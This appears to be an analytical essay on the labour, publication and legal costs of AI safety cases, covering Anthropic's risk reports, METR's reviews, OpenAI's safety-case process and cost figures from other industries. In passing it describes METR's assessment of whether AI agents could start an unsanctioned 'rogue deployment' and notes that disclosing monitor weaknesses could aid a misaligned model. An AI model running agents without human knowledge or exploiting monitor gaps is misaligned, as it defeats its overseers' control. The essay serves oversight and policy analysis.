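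The next full report came out on August 14 and was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs from page 17 to past page 83, so the chapter is longer than the entire Opus 4.6 report.

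Anthropic had also rebuilt the argument. The chapter now has eight main claims. It distinguishes misalignment that the company knows about from misalignment it might have missed, and a model that is misaligned everywhere from one that is misaligned only in certain contexts. It also includes a section on the limitations of the analysis and another in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. The structure that Anthropic had reused in February lasted about half a year. Part of the set-up work, S in the formula, therefore has to be redone whenever the old argument no longer fits the models.

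According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A company that describes its safeguards in this much detail has to check that they are working, which is a large job and hard to separate from ordinary safety work.

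METR reviewed two of the chapters. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic also shared a large amount of other private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

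The November review assessed the July 15 models, which were nearly four months out of date by then. A review that late can still improve the next report, but it does little to help someone decide whether to deploy a model.

Anthropic's control over the reviews loosened during the year. It could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report and the lightweight October review, but it didn't. For the November review, METR describes only a right to redact private information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

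### What Anthropic's policy requires

The February and August reports follow from Anthropic's own rule. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, made risk reports a regular duty, and the company amended the policy several times in the following months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 8, set the rules for the August report.

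Anthropic has to publish a report every three to six months, or two to four a year. Each report covers all the models the company has released publicly, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. A new release doesn't normally require a new report, but Anthropic has to produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier. This keeps n, the number of cases per year, down, but the saving is smaller than it looks because each report still has to contain several arguments.

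Each report has to include:

- the threats that Anthropic considered and how it chose them
- evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards and how well they work
- the risk that remains, for each threat and overall
- the reasons why the benefits justify that risk
- changes since the last report, including safeguards that Anthropic altered or failed to keep up

If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks anyway, it must also discuss those competitors. When that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

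Anthropic says it will work towards making external review a regular practice. It must get a review only if a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusion. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions are met. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought that it should next time.

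Under the policy's full procedure, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after its publication. A 30-day deadline therefore seems hard to meet for a report that long, at least if the reviewers want to see more than the text.

Since July 2026, an amendment to the policy has allowed a report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic explained that this lets its staff be thorough without having to add recent events at short notice. Opus 5 came out after the August report's cut-off date, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes, so the report didn't have to cover it.

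In the older amendment, from October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made teams run frequent evaluations instead of improving their methods. Both explanations are plausible, although a company has an obvious motive to present a looser rule as a better one. They suggest that tight deadlines cause more trouble than the length of the reports.

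### METR's report on four companies

An outside body can also write the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

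Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about its monitoring. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which private information METR could use, it wrote the public report. In the formula, METR did most of the writing (A) and the companies did part of the evidence work (E). The arrangement otherwise saved the companies little work, and METR thanked staff at each of them for putting "substantial effort" into a process that had no template.

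This arrangement probably lets a company contribute to a public risk assessment with the least work, because one author can reuse the same questions and structure for four companies. Under Google DeepMind's own framework, safety cases needed only internal approval. Through METR's exercise, however, outsiders examined Google's most capable internal model and published conclusions based partly on what they saw.

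The companies could not veto the public report, but METR made other concessions to get them to take part. Any company could leave without the public hearing of it. The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR was open about these concessions, but readers still can't use the report to tell whether one company's safeguards are worse than another's. A report on a single company would make that easier.

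### What the names and dates suggest about labour

| Document | Published | Main models | Time since release | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report (four authors, two internal reviewers) | October 28, 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 5 months (Opus 4) | Same day, after 67 days of drafts |
| Opus 4.6 report (53 pages) | February 11, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Less than 2 weeks | March 12, on two versions |
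| February Risk Report | February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Less than a month | May 8, on one chapter |
| August Risk Report (186 pages) | August 14, 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | About 2 months (Mythos 5) | October 20 and November 5, on one chapter each |
| METR's report on four companies | May 2026 | The companies' best internal models | Not tied to a release | METR was the author |

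The pilot is the only one of these reports for which we can estimate labour, even roughly. Opus 4 was Anthropic's most capable model when the authors started drafting, so they probably began no earlier than its release in May 2025. They had a full draft by August 20. Four people working full-time for those three months would total 12 person-months. Working half-time, they would total six, which happens to be the value assumed in the formula for writing one case. The authors may have spent much less time, since only their names and the dates are public.

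Even the higher figure would leave out most of the people involved, including the two internal reviewers, the team at METR, the employees who answered METR's questions, and the researchers who had run the tests. It also leaves out the revisions between August and October, which lasted over two months, though much of that time may have been spent waiting for replies.

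## The extra costs of making a case public

Suppose one team at a developer has written a safety case for internal use, another has reviewed it, and management has approved the model's release. Publishing the case would require several more tasks and expose the company to risks that can't be measured in hours of work.

### Preparing the public version

Before a company publishes a safety case, someone has to remove the details that would help attackers. How hard this is depends on the type of argument. An inability argument mostly describes tasks that the model failed, and an attacker learns little from those. A control argument describes safeguards, and readers can only judge safeguards if they know where they are weak. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes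 of its monitors finding a concern. Revealing that target is probably harmless, but a list of what the monitors tend to miss would be much more useful to an attacker. The list might also help a misaligned model, since developers train models on public text.

The redactor also has to notice details that are harmless on their own but dangerous together. That takes someone who knows the attacks well, so the job goes to the few specialists who worked on the case.

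Trade secrets are harder to leave out, because the argument often depends on them. A developer that wants to show its model is unlikely to have dangerous goals has to say something about how it trained the model, which its competitors would like to know. Anthropic gives a model's architecture, cost and size as examples of details that outside reviewers of its risk reports must keep confidential. Publishing a trade secret by mistake permanently ends its legal protection, which lasts only while the information stays secret.

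Lawyers then check that the text complies with export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other companies, and that it doesn't violate the privacy of anyone it mentions. They also look for sentences that someone could quote against the company later.

The authors have to rewrite the case for outsiders, who don't know the company's internal terms and can't ask a colleague to explain. Small errors matter more in a public version, as Anthropic found when it had to correct its April risk update.

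A company that publishes a safety case has to answer outsiders' questions about it, and journalists will pick out the worst thing in the document. The Next Web's headline on Anthropic's August report, for example, was about contractor chats that had run without bioweapon filters. A company that had not disclosed the missing filters would have avoided that headline.

A published description also constrains the company. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy changes. Someone therefore has to keep comparing the latest report with what the company does.

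### Adding publication to the formula

The labour formula needs one more term:

$$L = S + n(qE + A + R) + mP$$

P is the number of person-months it takes to publish one case, and m is the number of cases the company publishes in a year. No company has released a figure for P. Suppose it is 3, with one month for redaction, one for rewriting, half a month for legal checks and half a month for answering critics.

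With the earlier values, a company that writes four cases a year and publishes all of them needs 84 person-months instead of 72. The extra 12 person-months equal one person working full-time for a year. If it writes and publishes twelve, the total rises from 192 to 228. If it publishes only four of the twelve, the total is 204.

The estimate of P could easily be too low, especially for a control argument. If P were 6, the total for four cases would be 96. But publication would double the original total of 72 only if P were 18, which is three times the assumed labour of writing a case.

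If these values are roughly right, most of the work Clymer had in mind comes before publication. A company with four finished but unpublished cases could publish them with about 12 more person-months of work, which is very little for a frontier developer. If it still doesn't publish them, that is probably because of what publishing would expose it to.

### Legal exposure

A published safety case can cause legal trouble for the company. If the model later does serious harm, the people harmed can quote a claim that the model was safe as a false assurance, or quote an admission of risk to show that the company knew. Regulators can use both kinds of statement, and so can investors who relied on them when buying shares.

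Companies in other industries have faced legal action over public safety claims. In November 2018, a month after the first crash of a 737 MAX, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later charged the company with misleading investors, alleging that Boeing already knew that part of the flight control system posed a safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

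In the clearest AI example so far, Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the motion, the attorney general argued that OpenAI admits it doesn't fully understand its service and concedes that the technology threatens human survival. Mowshowitz wasn't sure that the suit had merit. The motion shows that government lawyers will use a developer's candour against it, but the quoted admissions are broad and don't depend on a published safety case.

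California's suit against OpenAI is weaker evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, as showing a "loss of control". It isn't clear whether the state learned of these incidents from OpenAI's own disclosures. Hugging Face was a victim and would have known about the breach whether or not OpenAI disclosed it.

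No court seems to have held a published AI safety case or risk report against the developer that wrote it, so the worry that one might is reasonable but still conjecture.

Keeping a safety case private gives a company only limited legal protection. In American lawsuits each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, and an engineering document doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer has read it. So an internal case that admits a risk already shows that the company knew about it. Publication mainly helps people who haven't sued yet, because they can quote the document in their first complaint. Some of the legal exposure therefore comes from writing a case at all. A company might respond by writing nothing down, which would be worse for safety than an unpublished case.

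Publication can also help a company's legal defence. A company that warned its customers about a risk and explained its precautions is in a better position than one that hid the risk, at least if it took those precautions.

Even a small legal risk can cost more than the labour. If publishing four cases a year raises the chance of a penalty like Boeing's by one percentage point, the expected cost is $2 million. That is twice the cost of the 12 person-months of labour, assuming a year of a specialist's time costs the company $1 million. Nobody knows whether one percentage point is realistic, but a cautious lawyer could advise against publishing even if the added risk were small.

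### OpenAI's internal safety cases

OpenAI is an example of a company that works with safety cases but publishes little of them. Its guidelines of September 28, 2026 concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

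The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

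In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks for a plan to pause every affected run when someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw. Senior leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board-level Safety and Security Committee, can read the cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them.

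This is a serious internal process, if OpenAI carries it out. But The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A case that allows a training run to continue doesn't show that the resulting model is safe to sell.

According to Bu, the guidelines call for the company to disclose publicly what it learns from investigating serious incidents, including reviews of what went wrong. They don't call for it to publish the safety cases themselves. OpenAI does not appear to have published a full safety case by the end of November, although it had agreed to show outsiders some of the documentation. Anthropic's risk reports are still the closest thing to a full public case.

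OpenAI has become more willing to publish its failures, though it keeps its safety arguments private. The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push* (2026) describes a framework under which the company will report misaligned behaviour even before its researchers have fully explained or fixed it. OpenAI released the framework with six reports on previously undisclosed cases. An incident report is legally less awkward than a safety argument in one respect, because it doesn't assure anyone that the next model is safe.

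On November 18 OpenAI said that its new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, slow its releases. As with Astra's earlier delay, the extra time is spent meeting the standard. Help Net Security reported in August that the stricter security rules had required a lot of engineering and caused significant costs and delays, and that many Astra workloads were on hold until OpenAI had upgraded their environments. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. OpenAI would face all of these costs and delays even if nobody outside the company read a safety case, so none of them belong in P.

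### Evidence that companies withhold safety work

In the best study of why companies keep safety knowledge to themselves, *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. These records could make every company's cars safer, but companies rarely share them. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their employer an edge over competitors. They also said that the data took a lot of work to prepare and that sharing it was politically fraught even within a single company.

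Twelve interviews can reveal a motive, but they can't show how common it is or how much it matters compared with legal worries. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a crash affects the passengers, who can choose another company's car, while a catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hit people who never bought anything from the developer. Customers therefore have less reason to pay extra for protection against such a catastrophe, and a developer gains less advantage by keeping what it knows about safety secret. But methods for supervising AI models can also make the models more useful, which gives a company an ordinary commercial reason to keep those methods secret.

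In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

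This is decent evidence that companies hold safety work back, but much weaker evidence about why. Writing a paper takes time, many results are too minor to publish, and some would help attackers. The embargo covered generative AI research in general, not only safety work. Former employees also may not know how the company weighs these reasons today. The most useful evidence would be about a finished safety case that a company decided to keep private, and none of this evidence is.

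### Redaction with an outside reviewer

The main reply to all these costs is that a company can release a redacted version and let an outside reviewer read the full one. The reviewer checks the argument and tells the public whether the redacted parts matter.

On paper, Anthropic's rules are close to this. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy says that Anthropic will try to keep redactions to a minimum, and it lists four reasons for them:

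- legal duties, including contracts with other companies
- intellectual property
- public safety, where the information could help someone cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

The list is not exhaustive, and "confidential business information" could cover a great deal. The protection against withholding too much from the public is the external reviewer. In a full external review, Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, for instance if sharing a detail would endanger its right to treat that detail as confidential. Anthropic says this would be uncommon and that it would not withhold information merely because the information is sensitive.

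The reviewer then comments publicly on whether they agree with the reasons given for the redactions, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they hide anything that matters to the points on which the reviewer and Anthropic disagree. The last comment is the most useful to outside readers, because they can stop worrying about a blacked-out paragraph once they know it has no bearing on the dispute.

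METR's November 2026 review came close to this, since METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. Its report on four companies was less helpful, because readers have to guess about any redaction METR didn't consider highly relevant.

OpenAI's arrangement is further from the ideal. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company announced agreements with the outside organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes OpenAI's promise to give Transluce "safety case documentation". Giving an outside organisation this documentation is the middle step between making a case and publishing it. But Transluce's job is to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and the pilot lasts six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). Transluce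 can't publish its results about internal-only models.

Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees the team can interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A company would also redact a public safety case for reasons of security and intellectual property. If it can withhold information from the reviewer for the same reasons, the reviewer can't vouch for what is missing from the public version.

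Apollo's terms include some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement. They don't reveal what OpenAI withheld, but they make it harder for OpenAI to withhold something unnoticed.

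Critics compare this with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That reply is fair for a pilot, but Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and a safety case depends on the company following them.

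Even with full access, reviewers can't read everything. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. If a document is public, hundreds of people can look for flaws that the reviewers missed.

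Redaction with review therefore gives the public much of the checking that full publication would, provided that the reviewer has the access Anthropic's rules describe and enough time to use it. It does much less for other developers, who can't copy a safeguard that has been redacted. For the company, redaction works well to protect trade secrets and details that attackers want, but it does little about lawsuits, because anyone can still quote the published conclusion. A reviewer's published criticism may add to the legal risk, since the company can no longer claim that nobody had pointed out the weakness.

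## What safety cases cost in other industries

AI companies haven't said what a safety case costs them, but older industries have published some figures. Most of these figures cover a whole safety regime, including building work and inspections, and the cost of the written case often can't be separated out.

### Offshore oil and gas

The best cost figures come from the British part of the North Sea, where a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, the government made every operator write a safety case for each installation. After November 1995, operators could not legally run an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

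For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), researchers from Aberdeen University asked companies what the new rules had cost them beyond normal operations. They got usable figures from 19 companies:

| Spending by 19 companies, 1992–1995 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing safety cases | 134.5 | 14% |
| Physical changes to installations | 779.6 | 80% |
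| Management systems, safety staff and training | 56.7 | 6% |
| Total, with minor items | 971.0 | 100% |

The companies spent almost six times as much on changing their installations as on preparing the cases. The changes included £201.7 million for temporary refuges, where workers can shelter from a fire or gas leak. Oil & Gas Journal's *UK safety rules to carry big price tag* had already called the cost of preparing the cases comparatively minor.

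Preparing a safety case included calculating how likely fires and explosions were and how many people they would kill, as well as writing the document. Most companies hired consultants for the calculations. But only six of the oil companies included their senior managers' time in their costs, so the researchers thought the industry's costs might be about £100 million higher.

Companies had to do most of the preparation only once. Spending on cases for existing installations peaked at £41.3 million in 1993 and fell to £8.9 million in 1995, when revisions and similar updates cost another £3.6 million. At first, companies had to resubmit each case every three years. Since 2005, they have instead had to review it thoroughly at least every five years. One manager complained about having to write separate cases for identically designed installations.

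The researchers put the cost to the whole industry at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the low end of HSE's forecast. If preparation made up the same 14% of the cost across the industry, the safety cases themselves cost between £165 million and £190 million.

Later official figures are much smaller because they cover only changes to the rules. When Britain revised its offshore regime in 2015, an opinion published by the UK government put the net cost at £196 million over ten years and allowed £30,000 per installation for independent verification. A later UK government review put the one-off cost of updating the emergency arrangements, including their description in the safety case, at about £20,000 per installation (range £4,200 to £36,000). The whole regime costs far more for a new kind of installation. HSE's *Options assessment* gives an early estimate of £590,000 to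 £2.1 million a year for each offshore hydrogen installation.

### High-rise buildings

England extended safety cases to tall residential blocks after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in which 72 people died. The new regime could cost industry nearly £3 billion over 15 years, according to Building Design's *Impact assessment shows estimated costs of new regime for 'higher-risk' residential buildings*. That total is a poor guide to the cost of a safety case, because the UK government's impact assessment also lists other items, including keeping digital records of the building, dealing with residents' complaints and handling appeals.

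Allsop's *Fee Proposal* offers to write the safety case report and take the owner through certification for £20,000 per building, plus tax. The proposal is an advertisement, and the price excludes any repairs the report calls for. But it shows how cheap the document can become when thousands of similar buildings need one and a firm can reuse its template.

The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Update to Part 4 of the Building Safety Bill's Regulatory Impact Assessment* estimated that certifying the buildings would cost the regulator £231 million over 15 years. The regulator recovers some of its costs from industry. The UK government's *Higher-Risk Buildings (Descriptions and Supplementary Provisions) Regulations 2023* explains that building owners can charge the regime's continuing costs to leaseholders. The people the safety case is meant to protect therefore pay part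 of the cost.

### A nuclear reactor design

In the US, a reactor designer's application for design certification is a close equivalent of a safety case, though American nuclear rules don't use that term for it. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, filed one with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 2017. According to NuScale, the application ran to nearly 12,000 pages, and more than 800 people worked on it over eight years. The company later said it had spent over $500 million and more than 2 million labour hours compiling the information, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*.

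At 160 hours to the person-month, 2 million hours is 12,500 person-months, or about 130 people working full-time for eight years. It is also more than 160 hours per page. Writing a page takes far less time than that, so most of the labour must have gone into the design, analysis and tests that the pages describe. The $500 million therefore includes the cost of much of the engineering, and no published figure separates out the cost of the writing.

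Before it applied, NuScale also paid its regulator, the NRC, more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of staff time to settle concerns about the design and its safety case, according to Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*. The review would take over three years and cost NuScale another $45 million, as Marc reported in *NuScale Applies for first SMR license with U.S. NRC*. The NRC spent over 100,000 hours on the first phase alone, according to AMS's *NuScale Completes NRC Phase One Review for SMR Design*.

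HSE charges offshore companies for assessing their cases as well, and HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* gives examples of how long this takes. They are tiny by comparison:

| Regulator's work | Hours | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, before NuScale's application | 43,000 | 270 |
| NRC, first phase of the review | over 100,000 | over 625 |
| HSE, small unattended gas installation | 133 | 0.8 |
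| HSE, deep-water drilling rig | 281 | 1.8 |
| HSE, longest of these examples | 629 | 3.9 |

The difference comes partly from what each regulator does. The NRC examined a new type of reactor in detail before anyone had built one. HSE checks an operator's argument about familiar types of equipment and inspects the installation later. A typical inspection takes three inspectors about ten days each, and an installation gets up to two a year, so inspections over the life of a platform can cost far more than the original assessment.

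The NRC thought afterwards that it could have used its time better. In its account of lessons from the review, it wrote that agreeing with NuScale on a list of the hardest issues had sped up progress. It thought a more concerted effort from the start would have kept the work on the issues that mattered most for safety.

### The Nimrod safety case

Spending money on a safety case does not necessarily make a system safer. The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how fuel leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, published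 as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's safety case was finished 18 months before the crash. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case was meant to find and deal with hazards that could destroy the aircraft. Engineers had introduced the fatal design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

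The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, did the first two phases of the work but left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of the hazards it hadn't properly assessed, H73, included the hot duct that probably ignited the fuel. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.

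Two other organisations could have caught this. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The team at the Ministry of Defence had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully either. It then had to deal with the open hazards itself, and classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a duct of the same kind burst on another Nimrod. This was clear evidence against the safety case, but nobody reconsidered the case because of it.

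Haddon-Cave's explanation was that everyone involved already believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He described the work as archaeology, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Staff dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways it wasn't. Deep budget cuts and constant reorganisation at the Ministry made it easier to treat the case as paperwork. BAE did not accept all of this and said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

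A bigger budget would probably not have helped the first Nimrod safety case much. The decisive failures were that people didn't read the reports and didn't say what was unfinished, and both would have been cheap to avoid. A second Nimrod safety case cost over £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101. Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence write its own cases, keep them short, and call them "Risk Cases".

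AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A few weeks of public use without a major incident reassured METR about Opus 4.6, a far shorter record than the Nimrod's three decades. A record that short is reasonable evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

HSE's 1995 evaluation contains the most direct attempt to measure a benefit. HSE compared the risk before and after the planned safety work in 13 safety cases that had enough numbers. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%.

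These deaths were calculated using risk models in the companies' own safety cases, and some of the work was only planned. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, so the figure is a poor guide to a typical installation. HSE warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause of the improvement. Companies had started making changes straight after Piper Alpha, and other new laws also applied.

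The companies reported less than £20 million in measurable financial benefits up to 1995, although all of them said there were other benefits they couldn't quantify. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives a much more favourable estimate, which it attributes to the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. By that estimate, the North Sea industry saved more than twice the total cost by avoiding accidents that would have been expected from its earlier record. But a comparison with the past can't separate the effect of safety cases from that of other factors, such as better valves or the shock of 167 deaths.

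People's opinions of safety cases are more positive than the accident data. In HSE's survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that risks were under control. Managers mostly supported the regime too, but complained about the paperwork. Confidence is a doubtful measure of safety, though, since the people responsible for the Nimrod were also confident that it was safe. HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) of the later offshore rules recommended keeping them, which suggests that the regulator still found the regime worthwhile after almost three decades.

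Safety engineers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has been a prominent critic of safety cases. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that North Sea data contradicted one of her claims and that she had given too much space to the Nimrod. But the North Sea figures mix too many causes together to refute a critic who asks for better evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) is sympathetic to the method but describes practice across industries as mixed, with many safety cases that companies don't use effectively.

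According to Habli and colleagues in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a serious test would require researchers to establish what a safety case is supposed to achieve, explain how it would do so, and then measure whether it does and at what cost. Nobody seems to have done this for a whole industry. It would be difficult because major accidents are rare and regulators usually impose safety cases on everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Safety cases probably help when people use them to look for problems, but nobody knows by how much.

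### What self-driving car companies publish

None of the costs so far include voluntary publication. Offshore operators send their cases to HSE, which doesn't normally publish them. The NRC put NuScale's application online with the proprietary parts removed, but that was part of the licensing process. Self-driving vehicle companies are the best example of companies publishing safety-case material without being legally required to.

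Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released its Safety Case Framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. Each divides into more detailed claims. Aurora said it wanted to be open with the public and to help the industry agree on how to judge safety. It later told investors what percentage of its safety case was complete.

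Aurora's published framework sets out the claims in its safety case without the evidence for them. In 2025 Aurora declared the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, complete and started running trucks without a driver. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that its system didn't need the observer. An outsider could use the framework to see which claims the dispute affected, but couldn't tell from it who was right.

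Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has published more about its methods. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023), a paper by Waymo staff, explains how the company decides that a vehicle is ready, which types of evidence it wants, and how it checks that its own criteria are good enough. The paper presents this approach as a blueprint for other developers. It doesn't include the completed case for a particular release, with all the test results and pass marks. Waymo also publishes data on its crashes and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers.

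In January 2022, Waymo sued California's motor vehicle department to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application, which someone had requested under the state's public records law. The disputed parts included how Waymo handles emergencies and analyses collisions. The department already had this information, so the dispute was only about making it public. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets, that competitors could exploit them, and that disclosure would discourage companies from investing in the technology. The court sided with Waymo the following month.

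Both companies therefore publish the structure of the argument, which has little downside for them, and withhold most of the evidence. This is consistent with interviews in which employees of such companies described crash data as a private asset. The exception is Waymo's published crash figures, which reflect well on the company.

### What carries over to AI

In the North Sea offshore industry, about a seventh of the money went on preparing safety cases, and most of the rest went on fixing what was wrong. The split for AI would probably be similar in part. OpenAI's delays to Astra suggest this, because they came from building protections. But if Clymer is right that writing the case is the main obstacle, AI differs from the North Sea. That might be true, because frontier developers already employ people to improve their safeguards but have very few who can write the argument.

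HSE's regulatory assessments took about one to four person-months, and the earlier formula used four for reviewing an AI safety case. NuScale's review shows that review can take far more work when the technology is new, as each frontier model is, and the regulator wants to examine all of it.

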